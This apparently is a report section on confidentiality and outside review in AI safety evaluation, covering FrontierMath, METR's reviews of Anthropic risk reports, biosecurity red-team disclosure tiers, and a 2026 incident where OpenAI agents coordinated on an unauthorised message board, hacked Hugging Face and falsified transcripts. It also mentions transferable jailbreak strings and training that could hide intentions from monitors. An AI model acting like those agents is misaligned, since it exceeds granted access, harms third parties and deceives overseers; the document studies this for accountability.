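On Tiers 1–3, the model scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, a gap in the direction contamination would produce. On Tier 4, it scored 30 points lower on such problems. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant, meaning that luck could plausibly account for both. Because Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, the gap there would have to reach roughly 15 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. These results give no good evidence of cheating, but they cannot rule out modest contamination.

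An earlier result also gives OpenAI some support. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch had held out. A rival's results are more persuasive. A mathematician who helped write Tier 4 says in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached about 90% on it by the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI's newest models scored only a little higher. OpenAI had exclusive access, so Anthropic got almost as far without the answers.

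None of this establishes how o3 scored 25% in December 2024. OpenAI ran that test without Epoch, perhaps on a smaller set of 180 problems. According to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a related model, o3-mini, scored 11% when Epoch tested it, well below OpenAI's figure. Contamination could cause a gap like that, but so could extra computing time, better tools or an easier selection of problems, all of which Epoch has suggested.

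Even if the questions were kept completely secret, a model might not have to do all the reasoning they were meant to require. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended reasoning. The problem's author had not known about the paper. Epoch allows web searches, so this did not break the rules.

### Who needed to know about the funder

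Contributors needed to know before they started that OpenAI would have access to the problems and answers, while they could still refuse. Telling them in January 2025 explained the arrangement but came too late for them to refuse. Readers needed to know when they saw o3's score, because OpenAI had the answer key and had run the test itself. Rival developers had an interest too, since OpenAI could practise on problems they could not obtain.

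Leaving out the sponsor's name was a small but material redaction, because it changed how far a reader could rely on a conclusion. OpenAI could decide when to disclose the name, even though it stood to gain most from a test that looked independent. Besiroglu later said that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. The right time to insist was during negotiations, when Epoch could still have turned down the money.

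Epoch has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. When it reports OpenAI's scores, it now states which problems OpenAI has. When the developer xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had not signed a non-disclosure agreement and would publish the results whatever they were.

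### Mistakes in a secret test

Keeping the problems private also meant that few people could check them. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review of a sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later put the known, uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

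The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the original problems. Epoch repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, including 43 in Tier 4. Publication would have let many more mathematicians look for mistakes, although problems this difficult would contain some under any access rule. The GPT-5.4 Pro scores above come from the uncorrected set, which is another reason not to read much into the gaps. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the new version.

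Epoch has also begun to build tests from unsolved problems, which have no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes one of these collections. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions to its problems, and has committed to offer this access uniformly and to give no one exclusive rights. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced another collection, with 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A problem can't be reused once it has been solved. Epoch says it charges for the checking programs partly because every solution shrinks the test, and new problems take a lot of work to write.

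## METR's reviews of unredacted risk reports

Unlike FrontierMath, where the evaluator had secrets to keep from the developer, a risk report involves sensitive material held by the developer, and outsiders need some of it to check the conclusions. Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR read text and evidence that Anthropic leaves out of its public reports. Anthropic decides what to cut, and METR can criticise those cuts but cannot reverse them. METR assesses the argument using the missing material and tells the public whether the cuts are misleading.

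### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for possible future duties under its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

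METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how METR checked this. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the complete draft, with its proposed cuts and the replacement wording. Anthropic also shared a critical review by an internal team, sample data from its earlier tests for misaligned behaviour, and the evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below its next threshold for autonomous ability. The METR team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and compare notes with Apollo, another evaluator that had tested an early version of the model.

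METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on the relevant dangerous capabilities. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging those capabilities. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

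To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, since someone who knew the subject might contradict a false answer. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had managed to interview only one person about the checklist and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview is weak evidence, but METR's follow-up questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic first said that training put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader with only the finished report, even unredacted,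 could not have prompted that correction.

METR could not directly verify everything it was shown, including Anthropic's estimate of the growth in "effective compute". This is a measure of how much computation it would take to match a model's performance if the algorithms had stayed the same. Anthropic used the estimate to support part of its argument, that Opus 4 did not differ dramatically from an earlier model and so experience with the earlier one was still a useful guide. It cut the estimate from the public version. METR thought the cut was appropriate but recommended telling readers what was missing, and Anthropic added a statement that it had shared such an estimate with METR. Members of the public can't see the estimate, so they depend on METR's reading of it, which in turn depends on Anthropic's calculation.

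### Four criteria for judging a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to judge the pilot's redactions by four criteria. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) used the same four for a later report on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Criterion | 2025 pilot report | Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what Anthropic cut, and how much | Small cuts, each marked in place, about data filtering, training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
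| Justification: whether the published reasons were right | Yes; the cuts concerned either misuse or commercially sensitive details | Mostly; METR would have described one of the five differently |
| Balance: whether the cuts fairly weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency | Yes; publication would have brought little benefit or done harm | Yes, though Anthropic could have published some of one passage at little cost |
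| Materiality: whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report | Two sets of details were material to METR's assessment: the compute estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 | The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic labelled four of the cuts "intellectual property protection". METR accepted these labels because most of the passages contained intellectual property. One did not, but METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth cut "public safety reasons". METR would have added operational security, because the passage also concerned protecting Anthropic's own operations. These corrections are small, but most readers will know nothing about the passages beyond their labels.

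METR's materiality criterion covers only redactions that affected its substantive disagreements with Anthropic. Redacting a passage that supports a claim METR accepts could therefore pass the test, even if nobody else can check the claim without that passage. In the pilot, METR went beyond the criterion and flagged the compute estimates, which supported claims it agreed with. Readers can learn from METR's finding on the Opus 4.6 report that METR would have reached much the same view without the redacted text, but they can't tell which of Anthropic's claims that text would have let them check for themselves.

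METR also applied the criteria only to text that Anthropic had removed from the report. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have included information it gave METR only in private correspondence, some of which was important. Anthropic told METR that its scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic check by Anthropic's staff suggested that those tasks were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. METR included both disclosures in its review, so the public learned more about these issues from the review than from Anthropic's report.

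### Two versions, and a right of veto

METR received the Opus 4.6 draft on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft of its review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report and returned it on 3 March. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers this revised version and omits two significant and six minor criticisms that appeared in the first. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first, because it assesses the report as METR originally received it. If METR had published only the second, readers would not have seen how much Anthropic had needed to fix.

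Under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked each review before publication. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic and METR informally understood that the check was to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could redact sensitive details or block the whole review. METR was allowed to disclose whether anything had been redacted.

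METR reported one such change. It reworded a minor criticism to reveal less about how training and scale had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the models were similar enough for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to be reassuring about Opus 4.6. METR disagreed, partly because of what Anthropic had told it in private. Readers of the review can see the disagreement but cannot judge how large the changes were. METR said none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

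Anthropic never used the veto on these reviews. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous than if the review had been secret, because people who knew about the review would have asked what happened to it if it was never published. Even so, METR wanted future publication checks to cover only redactions.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It considered several of the supporting arguments weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was available to everyone, with or without access to the unredacted text.

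### The automated-research section

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the risk of AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did not ask METR this time to comment on any specific redactions in the section. The five withheld passages that METR listed among its evidence came from the earlier sabotage report.

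Anthropic based its argument on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey, but published only summaries of the results. METR received a private supplement with an internal review, some of the monitoring results, the survey questions and summaries of follow-up conversations with staff. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published this material. A developer can therefore avoid the four criteria, even unintentionally, by leaving evidence out of a report rather than including it and then redacting it.

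In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and it reported that none of them thought so. When METR saw the unpublished questions, it found that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and opening, that it would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR thought this might influence how they answered.

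Five employees initially gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them and then counted all five as saying no, although it told METR privately that one had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected to counting that missing answer as a no, and said in its updated review that it expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only the company's summaries of those conversations.

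METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low based on its own tests and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic still had the right to veto the review, but it let METR publish without redactions.

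That counts in Anthropic's favour, since few companies would want to read that their evidence was inadequate. However, METR had accepted the company's overall conclusion in the pilot, in the Opus 4.6 reviews and here, so none of these cases shows what Anthropic would have done with a review that found high risk.

### One report on four companies

In its next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. The report covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR also asked for non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.

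METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the Anthropic reviews because no company could block the publication of METR's conclusions about the industry. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

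A company could still withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left after seeing an unflattering private report, and the four companies in the report could be the ones with the least to hide. METR offered confidential withdrawal to encourage companies to join a voluntary project with no established template, and it may well have been necessary.

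The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Several details that added context to its main claims were removed without any note. In Anthropic's sabotage reports, by contrast, readers could at least see where the cuts were and count them.

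METR also disclosed how its working relationships affected its reviews. It set what it called a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider particularly relevant to its main assessment. It said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

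Even so, METR stood by its results. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think the agents could have made one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its broad analysis and deep access let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

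The omitted material gives some support to METR's confidence. The companies removed context that had supported METR's main claims, so the public case looks weaker than the one METR saw. The criticisms METR omitted were ones it thought it could not properly defend. But both points depend on METR's own description of the missing material, which nobody outside the project can check.

### How far a trusted reader can replace the public

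Anyone who accepts METR's verdict on a redacted report is trusting METR to be independent enough to give an unwelcome one. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have given it access to models and free usage for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its need for developers' cooperation puts it under greater pressure, because it can't assess a company that stops cooperating. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably right while participation is voluntary, although a developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims also gains from METR's approval.

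It would help if someone other than the developer's management could request an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one for a risk report, but Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. He thought the trust should at least request one next time.

METR's precautions against leaks also make it harder for its own staff to criticise its work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff practise responding to awkward questions and must base any comments about AI developers on public information. Without such rules, developers would have good reason to refuse access. But few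 colleagues can check a restricted assessment, and an employee who thought the published version too lenient could not publicly cite the private evidence.

Even an unredacted report can omit facts the reviewer needs. The full text of Anthropic's February report, for example, left out the contractors' unfiltered use of Claude. A checklist can help, because a developer must then either disclose a problem or give an answer that its own employees may know is false. But it can't reveal problems that the people answering don't know about.

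Finally, the reviewer must be free to object. Anthropic kept its veto for the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October 2026, though they expected different terms in future. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic agreed that month to let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. A reviewer that can publish its conclusions may still be unable to publish the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

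METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less certain than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

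## Red-team findings that could help an attacker

Most of the passages that Anthropic cut from its Opus 4.6 sabotage report contained intellectual property. A transcript of a successful biological test, by contrast, may contain instructions that would help someone make a weapon, and those instructions stay dangerous even after the developer has fixed the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "information hazard" for material that may cause harm if shared. It also warns that researchers who study how AI could assist weapons development may accidentally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. This is especially likely in uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Researchers therefore often test harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The results are safer to publish,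 but readers must assume that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

### Three tiers for biological tests

On 18 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed rules for deciding how much to publish about biological safety tests of AI models. It draws on discussions with experts and reflects early thinking among the Forum's member companies, so the firms that would follow the rules helped to write them. The brief allows a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing will do no harm. Besides information hazards, it considers "attention hazards", where a report gives people an idea for misuse they might not otherwise have had.

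| Tier | Who receives the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Public | Anyone | Research question, field of biology, broad methods, testers' expertise, models tested*, example tasks*, method of analysis*, main findings*, results on public tests, limitations |
| 2: Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and go-between organisations | Complete threat models*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results*, outline of how testers enhanced the model* |
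| 3: Private | Those who need the information for a decision, such as the model's developer, deployer or evaluator, or national security bodies | Specific weaknesses in a model*, training data, private test sets |

An asterisk marks information that may belong in a different tier depending on the results. A threat model describes who might cause harm and how. Under these rules, the public might learn how accurately a model corrected faulty laboratory procedures and see one sample question with the name of the virus removed. A trusted researcher could also read how the evaluators designed the test. Only the private group would receive a prompt that made the model give hazardous answers.

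The experts disagreed about whether developers should publish details of enhancements, such as extra training or software tools that help a model perform better in a test. Many wanted them published, because a low score means little if the testers didn't try hard to bring out the model's abilities. The brief puts the details in Tier 2 but suggests that developers could publish the hours spent or the general approach.

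Some experts also wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. According to the brief, if a test shows that the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. That makes sense for safety, since there is more to hide when the model is dangerous. But the public may then get the least evidence about the most worrying models, and attackers could infer where to look from an unusually thin report.

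The brief gives conflicting advice about dangerous weaknesses in models that are already public. One passage recommends naming such a model so that outside security experts can help. Another says not to publish that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The brief does not name anyone to settle disputes over the right tier, so in practice whoever holds the results makes most of these decisions.

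The brief calls for regular review and updates. In October 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page still listed only the March version, although the Forum had since issued briefs on biosafety thresholds and ways to prevent misuse.

### What the public learns from a system card

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could not replace the highly specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming with a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

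The card also describes an automated test in which the model designs RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. Publishing these limits fits the brief's compromise on enhancements, and it lets readers object that the model might have done better with higher limits. Readers can also see that the expert panel was small. They can't check the experts' judgements, because they can't see the experts' conversations with the model.

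Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its chemical and biological tests by sensitivity. Some tests are public. One private group covers dual-use abilities, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, and another covers work that maps directly onto harmful biological agents or deliberate substitutes for them. Readers can therefore tell which results come from tests they can examine and which they must take on trust.

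Independent test-makers face the same problem. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which measures the performance and alignment of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, has 107 evaluations. The public can download two, with their task prompts and descriptions, but access to the full set is restricted. This is more than the single sample question the Forum asks for, but two examples cannot show whether the other 105 are sound. The errors in FrontierMath went uncorrected for a long time under similar secrecy, and fewer qualified people could safely check a biological test.

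### SecureBio's pilot review

One remedy is for specialists to review the private evidence, as METR has done. Anthropic gave outside organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for some risks, but it disclosed no such assessment of chemical and biological risk. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has instead tested specialist review on Anthropic's risk reports. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio published a pilot review of one report and was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the next, from August 2026, on terms that require approval to publish.

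The pilot describes a review in which an assessor has all the non-public data behind a company's risk assessment, gets answers to follow-up questions and can then draw public conclusions about the risk. Under the Forum's brief, trusted experts can see more than the public and give feedback on methods, but none of them is asked to tell the public whether the private evidence supports the published claim.

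Such a reader would be useful for one of Anthropic's risk reports. Its discussion of chemical and biological weapons includes a section on universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions, and on how Anthropic deals with them. Under the brief, the details of a working jailbreak would stay private. A specialist with those details could test whether a fix still works when someone rewords the attack, then publish the result without the attack's wording. But because Anthropic must approve publication, readers have less reason to be reassured if SecureBio publishes nothing.

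### When an outsider finds a flaw

SecureBio works with Anthropic by agreement. Someone who discovers a flaw while using a public model may have no agreement with the developer and no obvious person to tell. The software industry handles such discoveries through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps a flaw private for a time so that the company can repair it. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI lags far behind software security in this respect and should borrow from it. Adapted to AI, the process would run roughly as follows:

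1. The finder sends the developer a private report that identifies the model and version, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form, which would make reports easier to submit, reproduce and rank by urgency.
2. The developer acknowledges the report, tries to reproduce the flaw and tells the finder what it concluded.
3. The developer has an agreed period in which to repair the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for weaknesses in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days.
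4. The finder, the developer or a coordinator warns other developers whose models may have the same flaw, ideally while the first developer is still working on its repair.
5. The finder publishes an account of the flaw. If the developer has missed the deadline without a good reason, the finder may publish anyway.

The disclosure deadline settles many disagreements that a contract would leave to the developer. The developer can ask for more time or argue that a detail is too dangerous to publish, but it cannot keep a finding private by not answering.

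Several of these steps are harder with AI models. The same prompt can produce different answers, so a developer may wrongly conclude that a reported attack doesn't work. If the attack succeeds one time in five, a tester who tries it three times has about a 51% chance of seeing it fail every time, so the report should include the success rate and the number of attempts. What counts as a fix is also harder to define than in ordinary software. A new filter might block the reported wording but miss a paraphrase, so the finder should test variations before agreeing that the developer has fixed the flaw.

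When a red-team finding concerns biology, the finder can publish how the attack got past the safeguards once that information is no longer useful to attackers. The published account should never include the model's hazardous answers, because they remain just as dangerous after the model is fixed.

### Flaws that affect several models

An attack on one model often works on others, because developers use similar training methods and much of the same public text. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of characters that broke the safeguards of openly available models. The same strings worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

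If they had told only one company, the others could have stayed exposed after it made its repair. Suppose one developer fixes a shared flaw in two weeks and another would need six. If the finder publishes as soon as the first repair is ready, and the second developer learns of the flaw only then, attackers have six weeks to use it against the second model. If the finder tells both developers on the first day and waits for both repairs before publishing, attackers don't get those six weeks. Businesses that have built products on either model may also need a warning, because they may have to update their own software.

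The Forum's tiers fit this situation badly. Other developers belong to Tier 2, while the details of a specific weakness belong to Tier 3. Under the brief, trusted networks may learn that some model is open to attack, but not which model or how. A rival can't test its own model with so little information. It could argue that it needs the method to make a decision, as Tier 3 requires, but it often can't know whether its model has the flaw until it tries the method.

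It would be better to share the method first and wait to name the model it was first found in, because a rival usually needs only the method urgently. The Forum's exchange between member companies may already allow this, but independent researchers and many developers are not members. Longpre and colleagues recommend shared infrastructure for distributing flaw reports to everyone who may be affected. This would save researchers from contacting each company separately, but it would also create a collection of working attacks that criminals would want to steal.

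### Non-disclosure terms for hired red-teamers

Independent researchers can choose to publish what they find, at some legal risk. Red-teamers hired by a developer are paid and get better access, but often give up that choice. When OpenAI created a network of outside red-teamers in 2023, it told applicants that projects often came with non-disclosure agreements or could stay confidential indefinitely. It added that membership would not stop them from publishing their own research.

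Developers have good reasons to keep red-team findings confidential until they have fixed the system. A hired tester may work on a model months before release, with weaker safeguards than the public version will have, and may produce dozens of successful attacks in an afternoon. The developer needs to know that these attacks will not appear online before its staff have read them. Otherwise, it would probably hire fewer outside testers and give them less access.

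However, the same agreement still applies after the developer has fixed the flaw or decided not to. The developer can leave a serious finding out of its system card, or describe it so mildly that the tester no longer recognises it, and the tester cannot object publicly. A tester who works for two developers may also notice the same flaw in both models and be unable to tell either company that the other's model shares it, even though coordinated disclosure is meant to provide such warnings.

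Nobody knows how often developers bury findings, and the agreements make it hard to find out. Restricted reports are common even when an evaluator may say something in public. According to METR (2026) and Reuters, after tests of developers' internal monitoring in 2026, Anthropic received METR's full 26-page report and some METR staff received a redacted version; OpenAI received the full 61-page report by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and the public received a broad summary.

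### Expiry dates and legal protection

An expiry date on confidentiality would preserve most of its benefit while making it harder for a developer to suppress a finding. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share specific weaknesses more widely after a repair or after a preset time, such as 12 months. A non-disclosure agreement could adopt the same rule and let the tester publish on whichever date comes first. The tester would then not need permission to publish, and a developer that wanted a longer delay would have to argue for it.

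Neither the repair date nor a 12-month limit works for every finding. Meta released Code World Model with open weights, so anyone can download the model and run a copy. If a tester finds a dangerous flaw in such a model, the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. Waiting for a repair would keep the flaw secret forever, while publishing after 12 months would reveal an attack that still works.

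The agreement could set separate release dates for different parts of a finding. The existence of a serious flaw, and whether the developer has repaired it, could become public fairly soon. The attack method could be published later, after a review of whether it still works. Hazardous biological answers would stay restricted indefinitely. Someone would have to decide which part is which, and a developer should not be the only judge of whether a result that embarrasses it is also dangerous.

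Many developers' terms of use forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, so an independent researcher who reports a flaw may be admitting to a breach of contract. Longpre and colleagues want companies to run broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour for researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and a different group of colleagues, also asked developers to protect good-faith researchers from losing their accounts, which can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit.

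Developers reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. They can reduce that risk by setting conditions, for example by protecting only people who report promptly, avoid other users' data and follow the agreed timetable for publication. But a developer's safe harbour does not cover a researcher who tries the same attack on a rival's model, so finding out whether a flaw transfers may require permission from several companies. A biological test might also break weapons and national security laws, which a developer cannot waive, so the researcher would need clearance from a government.

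## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Outside researchers who report a flaw know what was done to the model because they did it, but after an incident the facts may be split between organisations that don't yet know they are looking at the same event. In July 2026, one company had the logs of a break-in and another had the records of the AI agents responsible, but for a week neither realised that the two were connected.

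Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In the outside investigation published the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been using a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

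### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had the first clues in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert, on 5 July, revealed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI told JFrog, the store's developer, about the flaw the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet understand why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

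Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out on 13 July and publicly disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

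OpenAI (2026) told the public about the breach on 21 July. It first called the main model "pre-release", then added on 28 July that the model was an internal prototype never meant for release. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends dated corrections like this because they preserve what a company knew at each stage. A conference talk on 5 August gave more details, and the two full reports followed three weeks later.

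What the authorities knew is less clear. OpenAI's account of its initial response names lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no government agency. Officials could read the public announcements in July. These facts don't show whether the law required a formal notice.

### Six days and seven questions

METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist would answer seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they concealed what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

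It was a fair question, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. But the answer also shifts some of the blame from the models to the test, and the agreed scope left out less comfortable questions: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had publicly called for investigations that trace misbehaviour back to training.

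OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July, so most of it fell outside the investigation.

The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask staff to extract each dataset.

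The investigators also could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. Giving the investigators the same access as employees, as Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded assessments, would therefore not have helped. The investigators could study what had happened, but without the model they had little means of testing explanations for it. They could not repeat the test with one condition changed, for example with only solvable tasks, to see whether the agents still attacked anyone.

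### What the early data would have hidden

The evidence improved greatly between visits.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | All 1.2 million | The broad categories of messages, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
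| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | All 1.2 million | A detailed chronology, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This method overrepresents attackers, so the sample can't show what share of the agents took part. The later set came from a search for agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they attacked anyone.

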